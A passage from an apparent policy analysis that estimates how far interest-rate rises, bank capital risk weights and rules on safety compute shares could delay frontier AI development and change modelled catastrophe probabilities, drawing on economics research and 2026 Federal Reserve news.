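This slightly overstates the gain, because each further month is worth less once research has slowed. Gan's full calculation gives 65.9 percent. In another case, which starts from a 25 percent probability of catastrophe, a month is worth only 1.7 percent, and halving research compute would lower the probability to about 20 percent at best.

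These figures assume that safety research continues as before. In Gan's model, safety learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety, not on the amount. A developer that lost half its chips would therefore learn about safety just as fast in the model. This is hard to believe, and Gan lists it among the model's limits.

The result changes a lot if losing half the chips slows learning by about 15 percent, as halving the safety share does in Gan's formula. Gan does not report this case, but his equations give a probability of about 74.6 percent, hardly better than at full speed. The developer would reach each level later, but with little more safety knowledge than it would have had at full speed.

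Moving compute from customers to safety reduces the probability of catastrophe more than halving research compute does. Gan considers a developer that raises safety's share of compute from 5 to 14.8 percent and lowers customers' share from 45 to 35.2 percent. Research keeps its 50 percent, so the shift causes no delay. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.7 percent, or to about 51 percent if the developer does most of the extra safety work early.

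As a result, customers lose 11.5 percent of the value of their services over the period. The developer could take the compute from capability research instead, but customers would then wait longer for better models. In the same example, each unit of compute taken from research reduces danger 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers, because it also slows the developer's progress.

A central bank cannot bring about either change by raising interest rates, because it has no influence over what developers do with their chips, but a rule on the share of compute used for safety research could. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes an AI Futures Project proposal to reserve at least 25 percent of compute for published safety research.

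### Competition between developers

Even a rule on the safety share can have less effect than expected when developers compete. In Gan's model, each of three developers gains from arriving first but takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. If each raises its safety share to 25 percent, speed becomes less dangerous, and they respond by putting all their remaining compute into capability research. The probability of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent under a common rule that also set the pace.

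For the same reason, Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits, will not slow the race.

Slowing one developer achieves much less than slowing all three. If one almost stops capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent of compute. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. This drop is about a quarter of the reduction from a rule that binds all three.

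A higher cost of capital could cause a milder version of this, since it would slow developers that depend on outside money more than those that can use advertising revenue.

### When delay does not help

An extra month gives safety knowledge more time to grow before models reach each new level, but also adds a month of exposure to existing models. At full speed in Gan's scenario, the gain from the added knowledge is 10.8 percent a month and the loss from the added exposure is 2.6 percent, which leaves roughly the 8.3 percent used above.

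If developers learned nothing about safety in the extra time, delay would only add exposure and so raise the probability of catastrophe. Very slow learning could have the same result. In Gan's example where safety already gets 14.8 percent of compute, slowing research stops helping if safety research is less than about 16 percent as productive as he assumes.

A pause stops the danger that comes from each increase in capability, but existing models could still escape control while it lasts. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, show this in a model of two firms. They assume that the danger depends on how far the best AI is ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a steady rate. If both firms pause while they are above the threshold, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up, and if they are below it, there is no danger for a pause to remove.

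In their model, firms also hold back voluntarily under a wider range of conditions when safety progress is faster. Government money for safety research might therefore help slow the race, but only if firms are already worried enough about disaster.

### Faster growth, and a better order

Some economists think that slower technological development could make catastrophe more likely overall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that stopping development would leave society exposed to risky technologies that already exist. Faster development can bring protective technologies sooner, and it makes society richer and so willing to pay more for safety. They conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

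In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) add that faster development shortens the time spent at each level of technology. Suppose a level carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year until society moves on to a safer one. The total risk is about 18 percent if society stays there for 20 years, but less than 10 percent if it stays for 10. They call the overall pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, in which risk rises as technology develops and falls once society is rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

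The disagreement with Gan is mainly about what improves safety. In his model, safety knowledge grows with calendar time, so extra time helps. If safety improves only as technology in general improves, slower growth delays safety improvements too.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument is about the growth of whole economies, so it may not apply to an 18-month race between a few firms. It is a reason against using interest rates as a safety tool, because a higher rate slows the whole economy, including the development of protective technology. It is a much weaker objection to a rule that slows only capability research.

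In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the principle of differential technological development, under which society should try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that the protective ones arrive first. This avoids having to choose between faster and slower development overall. Gan describes moving compute from capability to safety as a quantitative version of this principle.

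The principle concerns the ratio of safety progress to capability progress. By Tinbergen's logic, an instrument that slows both in the same proportion cannot change that ratio, however strongly a government applies it.

### The price of compute and safety effort

A higher price for compute could still change the ratio if developers responded by cutting capability research more than safety research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, built a model to find out when a higher price makes AI safer. Competing developers buy compute at a common price and divide it between performance and safety. A developer with better performance is more likely to win the market, but a disaster hurts all of them. For each developer,

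p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, s is the odds of avoiding a disaster, and Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute spent on each. A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to more compute, and θ measures how much harder it is to make a stronger system safe.

The main result is that, when developers are identical, more expensive compute improves safety if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose a higher price makes every developer halve both kinds of spending. The odds of avoiding a disaster are then multiplied by (1/2)^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. Suppose also that each developer starts with a 50 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. If θ is 1.5, the odds are multiplied by 1.19 and that chance rises to 54 percent. If θ is 0.5, the odds are multiplied by 0.84 and the chance falls to 46 percent.

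In the full model, developers also adjust how they divide their compute, but the direction of the effect still depends on the same condition. Jensen and colleagues found this by solving the two-developer case numerically for many combinations of values, so they do not claim a mathematical proof. The model leaves out developers entering or quitting the race.

Nobody knows what θ is for frontier AI. When discussing cases in which cheaper compute makes AI safer, Jensen and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which language models became more helpful and less harmful at similar rates as they grew. But the study compared models of different sizes, not different amounts of spending on safety research, so it is weak evidence about loss of control. A government that raised the price of compute to make AI safer would have to guess whether it was helping.

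The effects are also uncertain when developers pay different prices. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the subsidized developer can spend heavily on safety. A small subsidy can make disaster more likely by intensifying the race. Raising the cost of capital only for developers that depend on borrowing would give the others a similar advantage. Whether that made AI safer would depend on the size of the advantage and which developers received it.

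## Interest rates

On 16 September 2026, the US Federal Reserve raised its policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point, to a range of 3.75 to 4 percent. It was the first rise since July 2023, and the Fed's rate-setting committee approved it by 12 votes to 0 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

A rise like this can slow frontier AI only through a chain of effects. It has to raise long-term interest rates or lower share prices, which raises the cost of capital for developers and the companies that rent them compute. Those companies then have to buy fewer chips, and having less compute has to delay the developers' capable models. The effect weakens at almost every step.

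### Why the Federal Reserve raised rates

The Fed raised interest rates to reduce inflation. Its staff estimated that prices had risen 3.8 percent in the year to August, against a goal of 2 percent, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). The staff mostly blamed tariffs, higher energy and input costs, and higher prices for consumer technology, which they linked to the AI buildout. WYSO's *The Fed raises interest rates for the first time* (2026) reported that the war with Iran had raised oil prices and that diesel had reached a record $6.31 a gallon.

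Fed officials have since talked more about AI as a cause of rising prices. Data centres compete with other buyers for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. Smartphone prices rose in October at the fastest pace on record, according to *Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026). Personal computers and related equipment cost 9.7 percent more than a year earlier, according to Mint's *Will Fed chair Kevin Warsh’s AI optimism put him in a corner*.

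None of this concerns what AI models can do. Officials do not necessarily want to slow the AI boom, Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) reported in late November, citing Reuters, though many think it is pushing growth beyond what the economy can sustain. Fed chairman Kevin Warsh is more hopeful than most of his colleagues and expects AI to let the economy grow faster without more inflation. "I'm not exactly impartial about American leadership", he said in November, according to Mint's *Warsh says Fed is gaming out how AI could reshape economy*. He seems unlikely to raise rates to hold American developers back.

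The Fed left its rate unchanged in October. By late November, investors and analysts expected another quarter point at the meeting of 8–9 December.

### From the policy rate to the cost of capital

The policy rate is an overnight rate, but AI companies borrow for decades. The yield on a long-term bond depends on where investors expect the policy rate to go over the bond's life, plus the extra return they require for tying up their money. On the day of the September rise, the yield on 10-year US government bonds rose by only 0.02 percentage points, to about 5.01 percent, and the 30-year yield fell slightly, according to Global Times' *US Fed announces 1st interest rate hike in over 3 years* (2026).

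Those movements understate the effect of the rise because investors had expected it. In the weeks before the meeting, yields on two- to ten-year government debt had already risen by about 0.35 percentage points. According to the minutes, part of this increase came from a higher expected policy rate and a strong economy. Market commentators also pointed to the war, the Treasury's bond buybacks and heavy private borrowing for AI, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the Fed.

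Long-term yields can also move the wrong way. When the Fed held its rate in October, these yields rose slightly because investors grew more worried about future inflation, according to Hindustan Times' *The Fed's AI Puzzle*. By the same logic, a rate rise could make a 40-year bond cheaper to issue if it convinced investors that inflation would fall.

Warsh said in October that the margins borrowers pay over government yields had widened on some assets since the rate rise, according to Business Today's *US Fed holds interest rates steady*. But the September minutes describe margins on the largest cloud companies' debt as already wide before the rise, because the companies were selling so many long-dated bonds. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, expect the financing needs of AI data centres to be large and persistent. The industry's borrowing is therefore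 raising its own cost of capital, whatever the Fed does.

Share prices matter because companies also raise money by selling shares. If investors want a return of 10 percent a year, a profit of $100 due in ten years is worth $38.55 today. If they want 11 percent, it is worth $35.22, about 9 percent less. The same change lowers the value of a profit due in two years by less than 2 percent. Much of the profit investors hope to earn from AI is years away, so higher rates should lower AI share prices sharply.

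Other things move those shares much more, though. Wachter and Wachter model an economy in which AI brings fast but very uncertain growth. The return on safe assets rises by about half a percentage point, and the extra return investors demand for holding shares rises by about 3 points. In such an economy, a shareholder's required return would depend far more on how risky AI looked than on a quarter-point change in the Fed's rate. The investment firm Apollo draws a similar conclusion from market data in *AI Boom*. It argues that the rising share prices of the largest technology companies ultimately pay for the data centres, so broad financial conditions matter more than the policy rate.

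### The yearly cost of a chip

If a rate rise adds a full percentage point to a company's cost of capital, the effect on compute depends on the user cost of capital, which is the yearly cost of financing an asset plus the value the asset loses in a year.

If a company's cost of capital is 10 percent and its chips lose 20 percent of their value each year, $100 worth of chips costs $30 a year to own. Raising the cost of capital by one point brings this to $31, an increase of 3.3 percent. Most of the cost comes from the chips going out of date, which doesn't depend on interest rates. The table repeats the calculation for other assets, using illustrative numbers.

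| Asset | Cost of capital | Yearly loss of value | Yearly cost per $100 | With one more point | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 10% | 20% | $30 | $31 | 3.3% |
| Chips that date faster | 10% | 33% | $43 | $44 | 2.3% |
| Data-centre building | 10% | 3% | $13 | $14 | 7.7% |
| House | 7% | 2% | $9 | $10 | 11.1% |

One point weighs more than three times as heavily on the house as on the chips.

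Compute also needs electricity, cooling and staff. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) gives a simplified condition for AI investment to pay off. Yearly revenue must cover the capital spending divided by the equipment's useful life, plus operating costs, plus the cost of capital on the money invested. Only the cost of capital changes when rates rise. If operating costs add another $10 a year for each $100 of chips, the total yearly cost rises from $40 to $41, or only 2.5 percent.

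If a developer's compute falls by the full 3.3 percent, the delay formula from Gan's model gives 0.19 months, which is under six days on an 18-month path. If developers respond three times as strongly and compute falls by 10 percent, the delay is about 18 days. Gan's scenario starts from a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. The shorter delay lowers that to about 74.6 percent and the longer one to about 74 percent, provided that safety research continues as before.

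A 12-month delay would require a much larger increase in the cost of capital, about 165 percentage points if compute always moved in inverse proportion to its yearly cost and about 26 with the stronger response. No central bank would impose even the smaller increase on an economy with inflation under 4 percent.

Even the six-day estimate seems too high, because the calculation cuts all of a developer's compute at once, not just its new purchases. With compute doubling every six months, about half of the developer's chips after six months would be new, so a 3.3 percent cut in purchases would by then have lowered its total compute by only about 1.7 percent.

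Chip prices may also fall when interest rates rise. Aldasoro and colleagues point out that AI firms have invested far more than the semiconductor companies that supply them, which has pushed prices up. When factories are already producing all they can, weaker demand tends to lower the price rather than the quantity sold. In the example, a price cut from $100 to about $96.80 would bring the yearly cost back to $30. The factories would sell as many chips as before at a lower profit, so the rate rise would not reduce compute. This would hold only until chipmakers had time to cut back on building factories.

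### What happened after earlier rate rises

As of 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate of how strongly AI investment responds to interest rates. The closest evidence is on research and business investment in general.

Such effects are hard to measure because central banks raise rates when the economy is strong, which is also when firms invest more. Ma and Zimmermann (2023), in *Monetary Policy and Innovation*, therefore used a series of rate changes from 1969 to 2007 that economic conditions at the time did not explain. They tracked US innovation in the years after each change. The table shows their results, scaled to a surprise rise of one percentage point.

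| Measure | Fall | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in research, software and other intellectual property | about 1% | within 2 years |
| Research spending by listed companies | about 3% | after 2 to 3 years |
| Venture capital investment | up to 25% | over 1 to 3 years |
| Patents in important technologies | up to 9% | after 2 to 4 years |

If a developer's research compute fell by 3 percent, like the research budgets of listed companies, the formula would give a delay of about five days. If it fell by 25 percent, like venture capital, the delay would be 1.7 months. The venture capital estimate is imprecise because venture investment swings widely for other reasons, and a fall in new funding would not immediately reduce compute by the same proportion. Most of these effects also take two years or more to appear, which is longer than Gan's whole 18-month period.

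Ma and Zimmermann also doubt that tight money stops a technological revolution. Electrification continued through the financial panics of 1893 and 1907, and computers spread through the high interest rates of the 1970s and 1980s. AI seems to have followed a similar pattern in 2023. Venture capital had fallen sharply in every major sector since its 2021 peak, but investment in generative AI rebounded, largely because Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI.

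*Monetary policy and intangible investment* (Döttling and Ratnovski, 2020) reports a larger response. It uses data on nearly 9,000 listed US firms from 1991 to 2016, along with national data, and identifies surprises from changes in interest-rate futures prices in the half hour around Fed announcements. After a quarter-point rise in the one-year government rate, investment in physical assets fell by 2.2 percent in the national data and 4 percent in the company data, with the low point after three years. Investment in research, software and other intangible assets fell by only 0.75 percent.

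If those effects scale up, a full point would lower investment in physical assets such as chips and buildings by about 9 to 16 percent. The same cut in a developer's compute would delay it by two weeks to a month, and the upper end matches the month per point used in the earlier invented example. So a response three times as large as the simple user-cost calculation gives is quite possible, although it would again take about twice as long as Gan's period to develop fully.

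Döttling and Ratnovski offered two explanations for the gap between physical and intangible investment. Firms cannot easily pledge research as security for a loan, so it depends less on credit. Intangible assets also lose value faster, which makes interest a smaller part of their cost, as with the chips in the table. But in the journal version, Döttling and Ratnovski (2023) called the evidence for the depreciation explanation "mixed" and gave it a smaller role, which weakens the user-cost reasoning somewhat. Whether a firm needs to borrow may matter more than how quickly its equipment becomes outdated.

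Data-centre construction appears to have responded weakly to interest rates since 2022. Apollo's *Monetary Policy Transmission Mechanism Not Working for Data Centers* uses census data to compare it with office construction, which fell soon after the Fed started raising rates that year, while data-centre construction kept rising. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rates, because many people stopped going to the office and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Data-centre construction might have risen even faster if rates had stayed low.

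Fed Chair Kevin Warsh rejects the idea that AI investment is immune to higher interest rates. *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh's warning to AI investors* (Estrada, 2026) reports that he told journalists in October, "Interest rates get in the cracks", and cited as evidence that investors had become choosier since September. William English, a former Fed economist now at Yale, explained the opposite view in a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times: companies that expect only a few winners will pay an extra percentage point of interest to get there first. Both views could be right if a rate rise deters a marginal data-centre company but barely affects Google.

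### AI investment and the neutral rate

An interest rate slows the economy when it is above the neutral rate, the rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slows down. Economists usually state the neutral rate after subtracting inflation. Nobody can observe it, and AI investment may be raising it, because companies that want to build data centres compete with other borrowers for savings.

Suppose the neutral rate was 1 percent after inflation. With inflation at 3.8 percent, the Fed would have needed a policy rate of 4.8 percent to stop stimulating the economy, about 1.2 points above its rate before September. If AI investment then raised the neutral rate by half a point, as much as safe returns rise in Wachter and Wachter's model, the policy rate would be about 1.4 points below neutral after the September rise, so policy would have become looser even though the Fed raised its rate.

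A Reuters columnist warned of roughly this in 2026, when inflation-adjusted policy rates had turned negative while estimates of the neutral rate were climbing. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis see a smaller effect so far. In *How is AI influencing interest rates* (Horwich, 2026), Alisdair McKay notes that private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of the US economy since 2018, because a fall in housing investment offset the rise in data-centre spending. Cristina Arellano adds that the neutral rate depends more on consumption than on investment, and that technology makes up about 15 percent of US output but only 7 percent of consumption.

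AI also raises spending through the stock market. McKay estimates that households spend about 3 cents a year of each extra dollar of share wealth. Given the rise in share prices since late 2022, that adds 0.5 to 1 percent of GDP to annual consumption.

When the Fed raises its rate, a developer pays more for capital than it would if the Fed did nothing, even if the neutral rate has also risen. But a rise in the neutral rate caused by AI usually means that companies expect higher profits from AI, which make the higher financing cost worth paying.

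The feedback also works in reverse, which matters more for using rates as a safety tool. If a rate rise did slow AI investment, demand would weaken, inflation would ease and the neutral rate would fall. A central bank with an inflation target would then cut its rate and undo part of the slowdown. Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee told reporters in November that he would worry less about overheating if investment slowed sharply, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. To sustain the slowdown, the Fed would have to hold rates higher than inflation required, and so miss its own target.

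Lenzu (2026) argues in *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy* that AI makes the neutral rate and the economy's capacity harder to judge but gives central banks no reason to change their objectives. This uncertainty makes it hard for a central bank to know how strongly it is restraining the economy as a whole, let alone one industry.

### Housing and smaller firms

If AI companies hardly respond to higher rates, the Fed has to reduce spending elsewhere to bring inflation down. The Wall Street Journal article lists housing, commercial property, small businesses, and consumers on low and middle incomes as the likely places, though few of them had much to do with the inflation. Jonathan Pingle, the chief US economist at the bank UBS, said it was "almost like the Fed needs two interest rates", one for AI and the share wealth it creates and one for everything else. His remark illustrates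 Tinbergen's Rule, which says that policymakers need at least as many independent instruments as they have targets.

Selma Hepp, chief economist at the property data firm Cotality, made a similar complaint when the Fed raised its rate in September. In her view, the rise would do little about petrol prices or tariffs and would further weaken demand for houses.

The pattern had begun before the September rise. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) finds that spending on information technology contributed most to the growth of US investment over three quarters, while spending on housing and business buildings fell. McKay and Arellano's colleagues at the Minneapolis Fed attribute part of the weakness in construction to already high interest rates. Data centres add to this weakness by raising the price of building materials, and may draw money away from housing.

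Some evidence counts against this worry. Aldasoro and colleagues compared 32 economies and found that total investment tended to be higher in countries better prepared for AI, which suggests that the boom has not come at the expense of housing. But a comparison between countries cannot show how a rate rise affects any one of them. Warsh said in October that US business investment was spreading beyond technology. If he is right, a rate rise would slow investment in more sectors outside technology, and might affect AI even less.

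### Raising rates against booms

Economists have argued for decades about whether central banks should raise rates to restrain a boom in credit or asset prices when inflation alone would not justify it. They call this leaning against the wind. The debate is about financial crises, but its main points also apply to AI.

Warsh's remark about cracks echoes a 2013 speech, *Overheating in Credit Markets*, by Jeremy Stein, a Harvard economist who was then a Fed governor. Stein conceded that monetary policy might not be quite the right tool against excessive risk-taking, but argued that, unlike supervision, it "gets in all of the cracks". A bank, an offshore hedge fund and an off-balance-sheet vehicle may answer to different regulators or to none, but all face the same market interest rates. A higher rate can therefore affect lenders that no supervisor covers.

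Stein's point applies to AI to some extent, since private credit funds and special-purpose vehicles now finance many data centres. It applies less to capability risk than to financial risk, because a higher rate directly changes the incentives of reckless lenders but hardly affects how a developer trains, tests and contains a model.

Lars Svensson, a former deputy governor of Sweden's central bank, compared the benefits and costs of raising interest rates in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Leaning Against the Wind* (2017). Higher rates make a crisis a little less likely, but they also raise unemployment. Less obviously, if a crisis comes anyway, it hits an economy that the higher rates have already weakened.

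Suppose, using numbers close to Svensson's, that a crisis adds 5 points to unemployment and has a 6 percent chance of being under way at any time, and that raising rates by one point for a year adds half a point to unemployment. If the loss grows with the square of the extra unemployment, the expected loss without the rate rise is 6 percent of 25, or 1.5. With the rate rise, the loss is 0.25 in normal times and 30.25 in a crisis, so the rise would have to cut the chance of a crisis from 6 percent to about 4.2 percent to break even. Svensson's estimates of the actual reduction were far smaller, and he concluded that the harm exceeded the benefits by a wide margin.

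Raising interest rates to slow AI seems to do badly on the same test. Half a point of unemployment is about 850,000 people in an American labour force of roughly 170 million, and the rate rise would delay AI by between a few days and a month. Someone who believes Gan's scenario could answer that cutting the probability of a catastrophe by even 0.4 percentage points justifies at least that much unemployment. That may be right, but the gain could be close to zero if the rate rise also slowed safety research.

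Moritz Schularick, Lucas ter Steege and Felix Ward raised a different objection in *Leaning against the Wind and Crisis Risk* (2021). They studied financial booms in advanced economies since the nineteenth century and found that raising rates during a boom was more likely to trigger a crisis than to prevent one. By the time a boom is obvious, many borrowers can survive only if credit stays cheap.

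A crash would cut AI investment abruptly, rather than gradually as the user cost implies. "There's a point at which it breaks", Vincent Reinhart of BNY Investments told the Wall Street Journal. Small rate rises might do almost nothing until a few heavily indebted data-centre companies failed and lenders stopped lending to the rest. That could delay frontier AI by many months. But nobody could choose the size or date of the delay, and a government that caused a financial crisis to slow AI would probably spend the following year trying to revive investment, including in AI.

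The main US share indexes fell into a correction in November 2026, partly because investors doubted that AI spending would pay off, and then recovered much of the loss within weeks. Krishna Guha of the research firm Evercore ISI wrote that Warsh had to keep the Fed's credibility on inflation without being remembered as the chairman who burst the AI boom. A central banker with this worry will be slow to raise rates while markets are falling, no matter how dangerous AI models have become.

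### Which developers a rise hurts

Higher rates affect the weakest borrowers first and the companies with the most cash last. According to Mint's column on Warsh's optimism, debt yields surged in October for CoreWeave, which rents AI chips to developers, and for similar companies that depend on borrowing, as investors worried about data-centre financing. These companies do not build frontier models, but they pass their costs on when their customers sign new contracts.

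OpenAI and Anthropic are exposed through those contracts and through their private investors, whose money may respond to rates somewhat like the venture capital in Ma and Zimmermann's data. Google and Meta are better protected, but Ma and Zimmermann found that large listed companies also patented less after a rate rise, probably because demand for their products fell. A slowdown that cut advertising budgets would reduce both companies' revenue.

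A higher American interest rate may not slow foreign developers at all. The European Central Bank also raised its rate in 2026, but the Fed's minutes describe domestic demand in China as still weak, so China's central bank had little reason to follow. A higher American rate would then slow American developers relative to Chinese ones.

Higher interest rates would slow each AI developer by an amount that depends on its finances. They would hold back a careful developer that had to borrow, but not a careless one with plenty of cash.

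### Whether safety research goes too

A developer short of money could cut safety research first or protect it, and that choice matters more than the delay. The developer in Gan's model uses 50 units of compute for capability research, 5 for safety research and 45 for customers. In the simple example, a one-point rise in its cost of capital reduces its compute by 3.3 units.

If the developer spreads the 3.3-unit cut across everything in proportion, safety research loses about 0.2 units and capability arrives six days later. If it protects its customers and cuts safety and capability research by 6 percent each, the delay is about 11 days. But if it takes the whole cut from safety research, the safety budget falls by two thirds and capability is not delayed.

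A developer could instead keep all 5 units for safety by cutting slightly more from everything else. Its choice would depend on its managers, public pressure and any rules that applied to it.

A rate rise that slowed AI companies by lowering their value could also reduce funding for safety research outside those companies. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest funders of this research and gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Donors whose wealth is in technology shares have less to give when those shares fall.

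## Bank capital rules

A risk weight, unlike an interest rate, can target loans to AI projects. If a supervisor raised that weight, banks would have to fund more of each loan with capital. Capital costs them more than deposits do, so they would charge AI borrowers more. The higher weight would apply only to bank loans, however, and AI companies can raise money in many other ways.

### The price of a loan

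The rise in the interest rate on a loan is roughly

capital requirement × rise in risk weight × (cost of equity − cost of debt)

Suppose the capital requirement is 12 percent. With a risk weight of 100 percent, a bank funds each dollar of a loan with 12 cents of capital and 88 cents of deposits and other debt. With a weight of 150 percent, it needs 18 cents of capital. If shareholders expect a return 8 percentage points higher than the bank pays on its debt, replacing 6 cents of debt with capital adds 0.06 × 8, or 0.48 percentage points, to the annual cost of funding the loan. A borrower with a $1 billion loan would pay $4.8 million more a year.

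An actual rule change gives almost the same estimate. US regulators raised the risk weight by half on a category of construction loans called high-volatility commercial real estate. Glancy and Kurtzman (2022), in *How Do Capital Requirements Affect Loan Rates?*, compared loans whose terms put them inside or outside the category, and loans that would spend more or less time under the new rule. They found that each extra percentage point of required capital raised loan rates by 0.085 percentage points, so six points would add 0.51. An earlier version, Glancy and Kurtzman (2018), put the effect at 0.095 points.

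In theory the effect could be much smaller. A bank with more capital is safer, so its shareholders and lenders should accept lower returns. Under the Modigliani–Miller theorem, which assumes there are no taxes or hidden information, this saving cancels the whole cost of the extra capital. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, review evidence that real banks find equity expensive. Banks can deduct interest but not dividends from their taxable income, and investors tend to suspect that a bank selling new shares knows they are overpriced.

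### From the loan price to a delay

Nobody seems to have published the share of AI funding that comes from banks, so the 15 percent used here is an assumption. The rest would come from companies' own cash, bonds, shares and private credit. If only the bank loans become more expensive, the average cost of funds rises by 0.15 × 0.48, or about 0.07 percentage points.

In the earlier example, $100 of chips cost $30 a year to own. Another 0.07 points adds 7 cents to that yearly cost, or 0.24 percent. If compute falls by the same percentage, Gan's formula gives a delay of about 0.4 days. The table repeats the calculation for larger bank shares and for a rule requiring banks to fund AI loans entirely with capital.

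| Banks' share of funding | Capital per dollar lent | Rise in average cost of funds | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 18 cents | 0.07 points | 0.4 days |
| 50% | 18 cents | 0.24 points | 1.4 days |
| 100% | 18 cents | 0.48 points | 2.7 days |
| 15% | $1 | 1.06 points | 6 days |

The rule in the last row would require a risk weight of 833 percent. If AI companies paid the resulting higher rate on their loans, it would delay AI by about as much as a one-point rise in every interest rate, while sparing home buyers most of the damage that a general rise would do. But AI companies would probably sell bonds instead. If a company can sell bonds at a rate 0.2 points above what it used to pay its bank, the rule cannot raise its borrowing cost by more than 0.2 points.

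In the earlier invented example, one unit of a capital charge delayed AI by half a month. If a unit is one percentage point of required capital, the calculation here gives a delay of less than two hours, so the invented figure was more than 200 times too large.

### How much lending moves elsewhere

Banks may respond by refusing loans as well as by charging more for them, so a capital rule could affect lending more than the change in price suggests. The best evidence comes from Britain, where the Financial Services Authority, then the bank regulator, set a separate minimum capital ratio for each bank. The minimums ranged from 8 to 23 percent, and the regulator revised them from time to time.

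Aiyar and colleagues used confidential data on these ratios from 1998 to 2007. Comparing banks is difficult because a regulator might raise the ratio of a bank whose loans were going bad, and that bank might have lent less anyway. But the regulator mostly judged banks on their organisation and reporting systems, and Aiyar and colleagues found that changes in the ratios did not follow changes in loan losses. They also accounted for differences in demand by tracking employment in the industries each bank lent to.

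A one-percentage-point rise in a bank's required capital ratio reduced the growth of its lending to businesses by 5.7 to 8 percentage points in total. Banks did not appear to raise more capital, and they met the higher ratio by reducing their lending.

Other lenders replaced part of what they cut. The study covers 104 banks that the British regulator supervised for capital and 173 branches of foreign banks that followed their home countries' capital rules. When the supervised banks cut lending by 1 percent, the foreign branches that competed with them raised theirs by about 3 percent. The average branch lent only £630 million, compared with £9.5 billion for the average supervised bank, but there were more branches. The leakage was therefore about

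3 × (0.63 / 9.5) × (173 / 104) = 0.33

or a third of the original cut. Aiyar and colleagues consider this a lower bound, because it leaves out loans from abroad and money that companies raised by selling securities.

Suppose the British results applied to AI loans and a 6-point rise in required capital cut bank lending to AI by 40 percent. If banks supply 15 percent of AI companies' funding, the companies would lose 6 percent of it, or 4 percent if other lenders replaced a third of the cut. A 4 percent cut in compute would delay frontier AI by about a week. This is a much larger effect than the price calculation gives, but it is probably an overestimate, because most British changes were much smaller than 6 points and applied to a bank's whole loan book.

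Leakage would probably also be higher for AI, because many AI borrowers are very large international firms. Aiyar and colleagues argue that foreign lenders struggle to replace local banks because they know less about local borrowers, but that this matters little for such firms. If other lenders replaced four fifths of the missing loans, the delay would fall to about two days.

Banking regulators have a partial remedy for leakage between countries. Under the international Basel III rules, when one country raises its countercyclical buffer (extra capital that banks must build up during credit booms), other countries are supposed to apply the same buffer to their own banks' loans there. A similar agreement could cover AI loans, but it would not affect bonds or private credit.

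### The American leveraged-loan guidance

The United States has already tried to discourage banks from making one kind of loan. In 2013, three federal agencies issued guidance on leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. The agencies were worried about the rapid growth of this lending, its weakening standards and the number of unregulated investors buying the loans. The guidance did not change capital requirements, but it similarly singled out a type of loan and applied only to banks.

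Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the supervisory guidance on leveraged lending mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the agencies had clarified it. Leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks, which also borrowed more from banks, possibly to fund the new loans. Their earlier post, *Did the Supervisory Guidance on Leveraged Lending Work?* (2016), describes the same pattern. If the money did go into these loans, the banks were still financing risky companies through nonbanks.

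This could easily happen with AI, because private credit funds already lend to data-centre companies and borrow from banks. A supervisor could raise the risk weight on bank loans to those funds too. But a fund lends to many kinds of companies, so the supervisor would have to either find out how much of each fund's money went to AI or penalise funds that lent little to AI companies.

Two of the agencies have since withdrawn the guidance, as CeFPro's *US Regulators Free Banks to Re-enter Risky Lending Market* reported in December 2025. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Rule Shift Raises Leveraged Lending Risk for Banks and Nonbanks*, the agencies acknowledged that the guidance had pushed a large volume of lending out of banks. PYMNTS also describes research in which companies that borrowed from nonbanks spent more on acquisitions and expansion soon afterwards. If AI companies did the same, a rule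 meant to slow them might move some of them to lenders who let them grow faster. This is only a possibility, though, because Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had looser lending policies than banks.

The move from banks to nonbanks is much broader than this episode. *Evolution of Debt Financing Toward Less Regulated Financial Intermediaries* attributes it mainly to regulation, and notes that bank rules make it costly for banks to lend to companies with negative earnings. Some young AI companies probably have negative earnings already. Banks still provide most credit lines, which companies draw on when they need cash, so a higher risk weight would probably affect credit lines more than the long-term debt that pays for data centres.

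### Which loans banks drop

Even without nonbanks, a higher risk weight on AI loans might not reduce AI lending. Oehmke and Opp (2025) studied this problem for polluting companies in *Green Capital Requirements*, as part of a wider dispute over whether financial regulators should act on climate change. According to the journal version's abstract, the model applies whenever a capital regulator cares about both the risk of loans and who receives them.

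In the model, banks have a limited amount of capital and lend first to the borrowers who can pay them the most for using it. The most a bank can earn on its capital from a loan is

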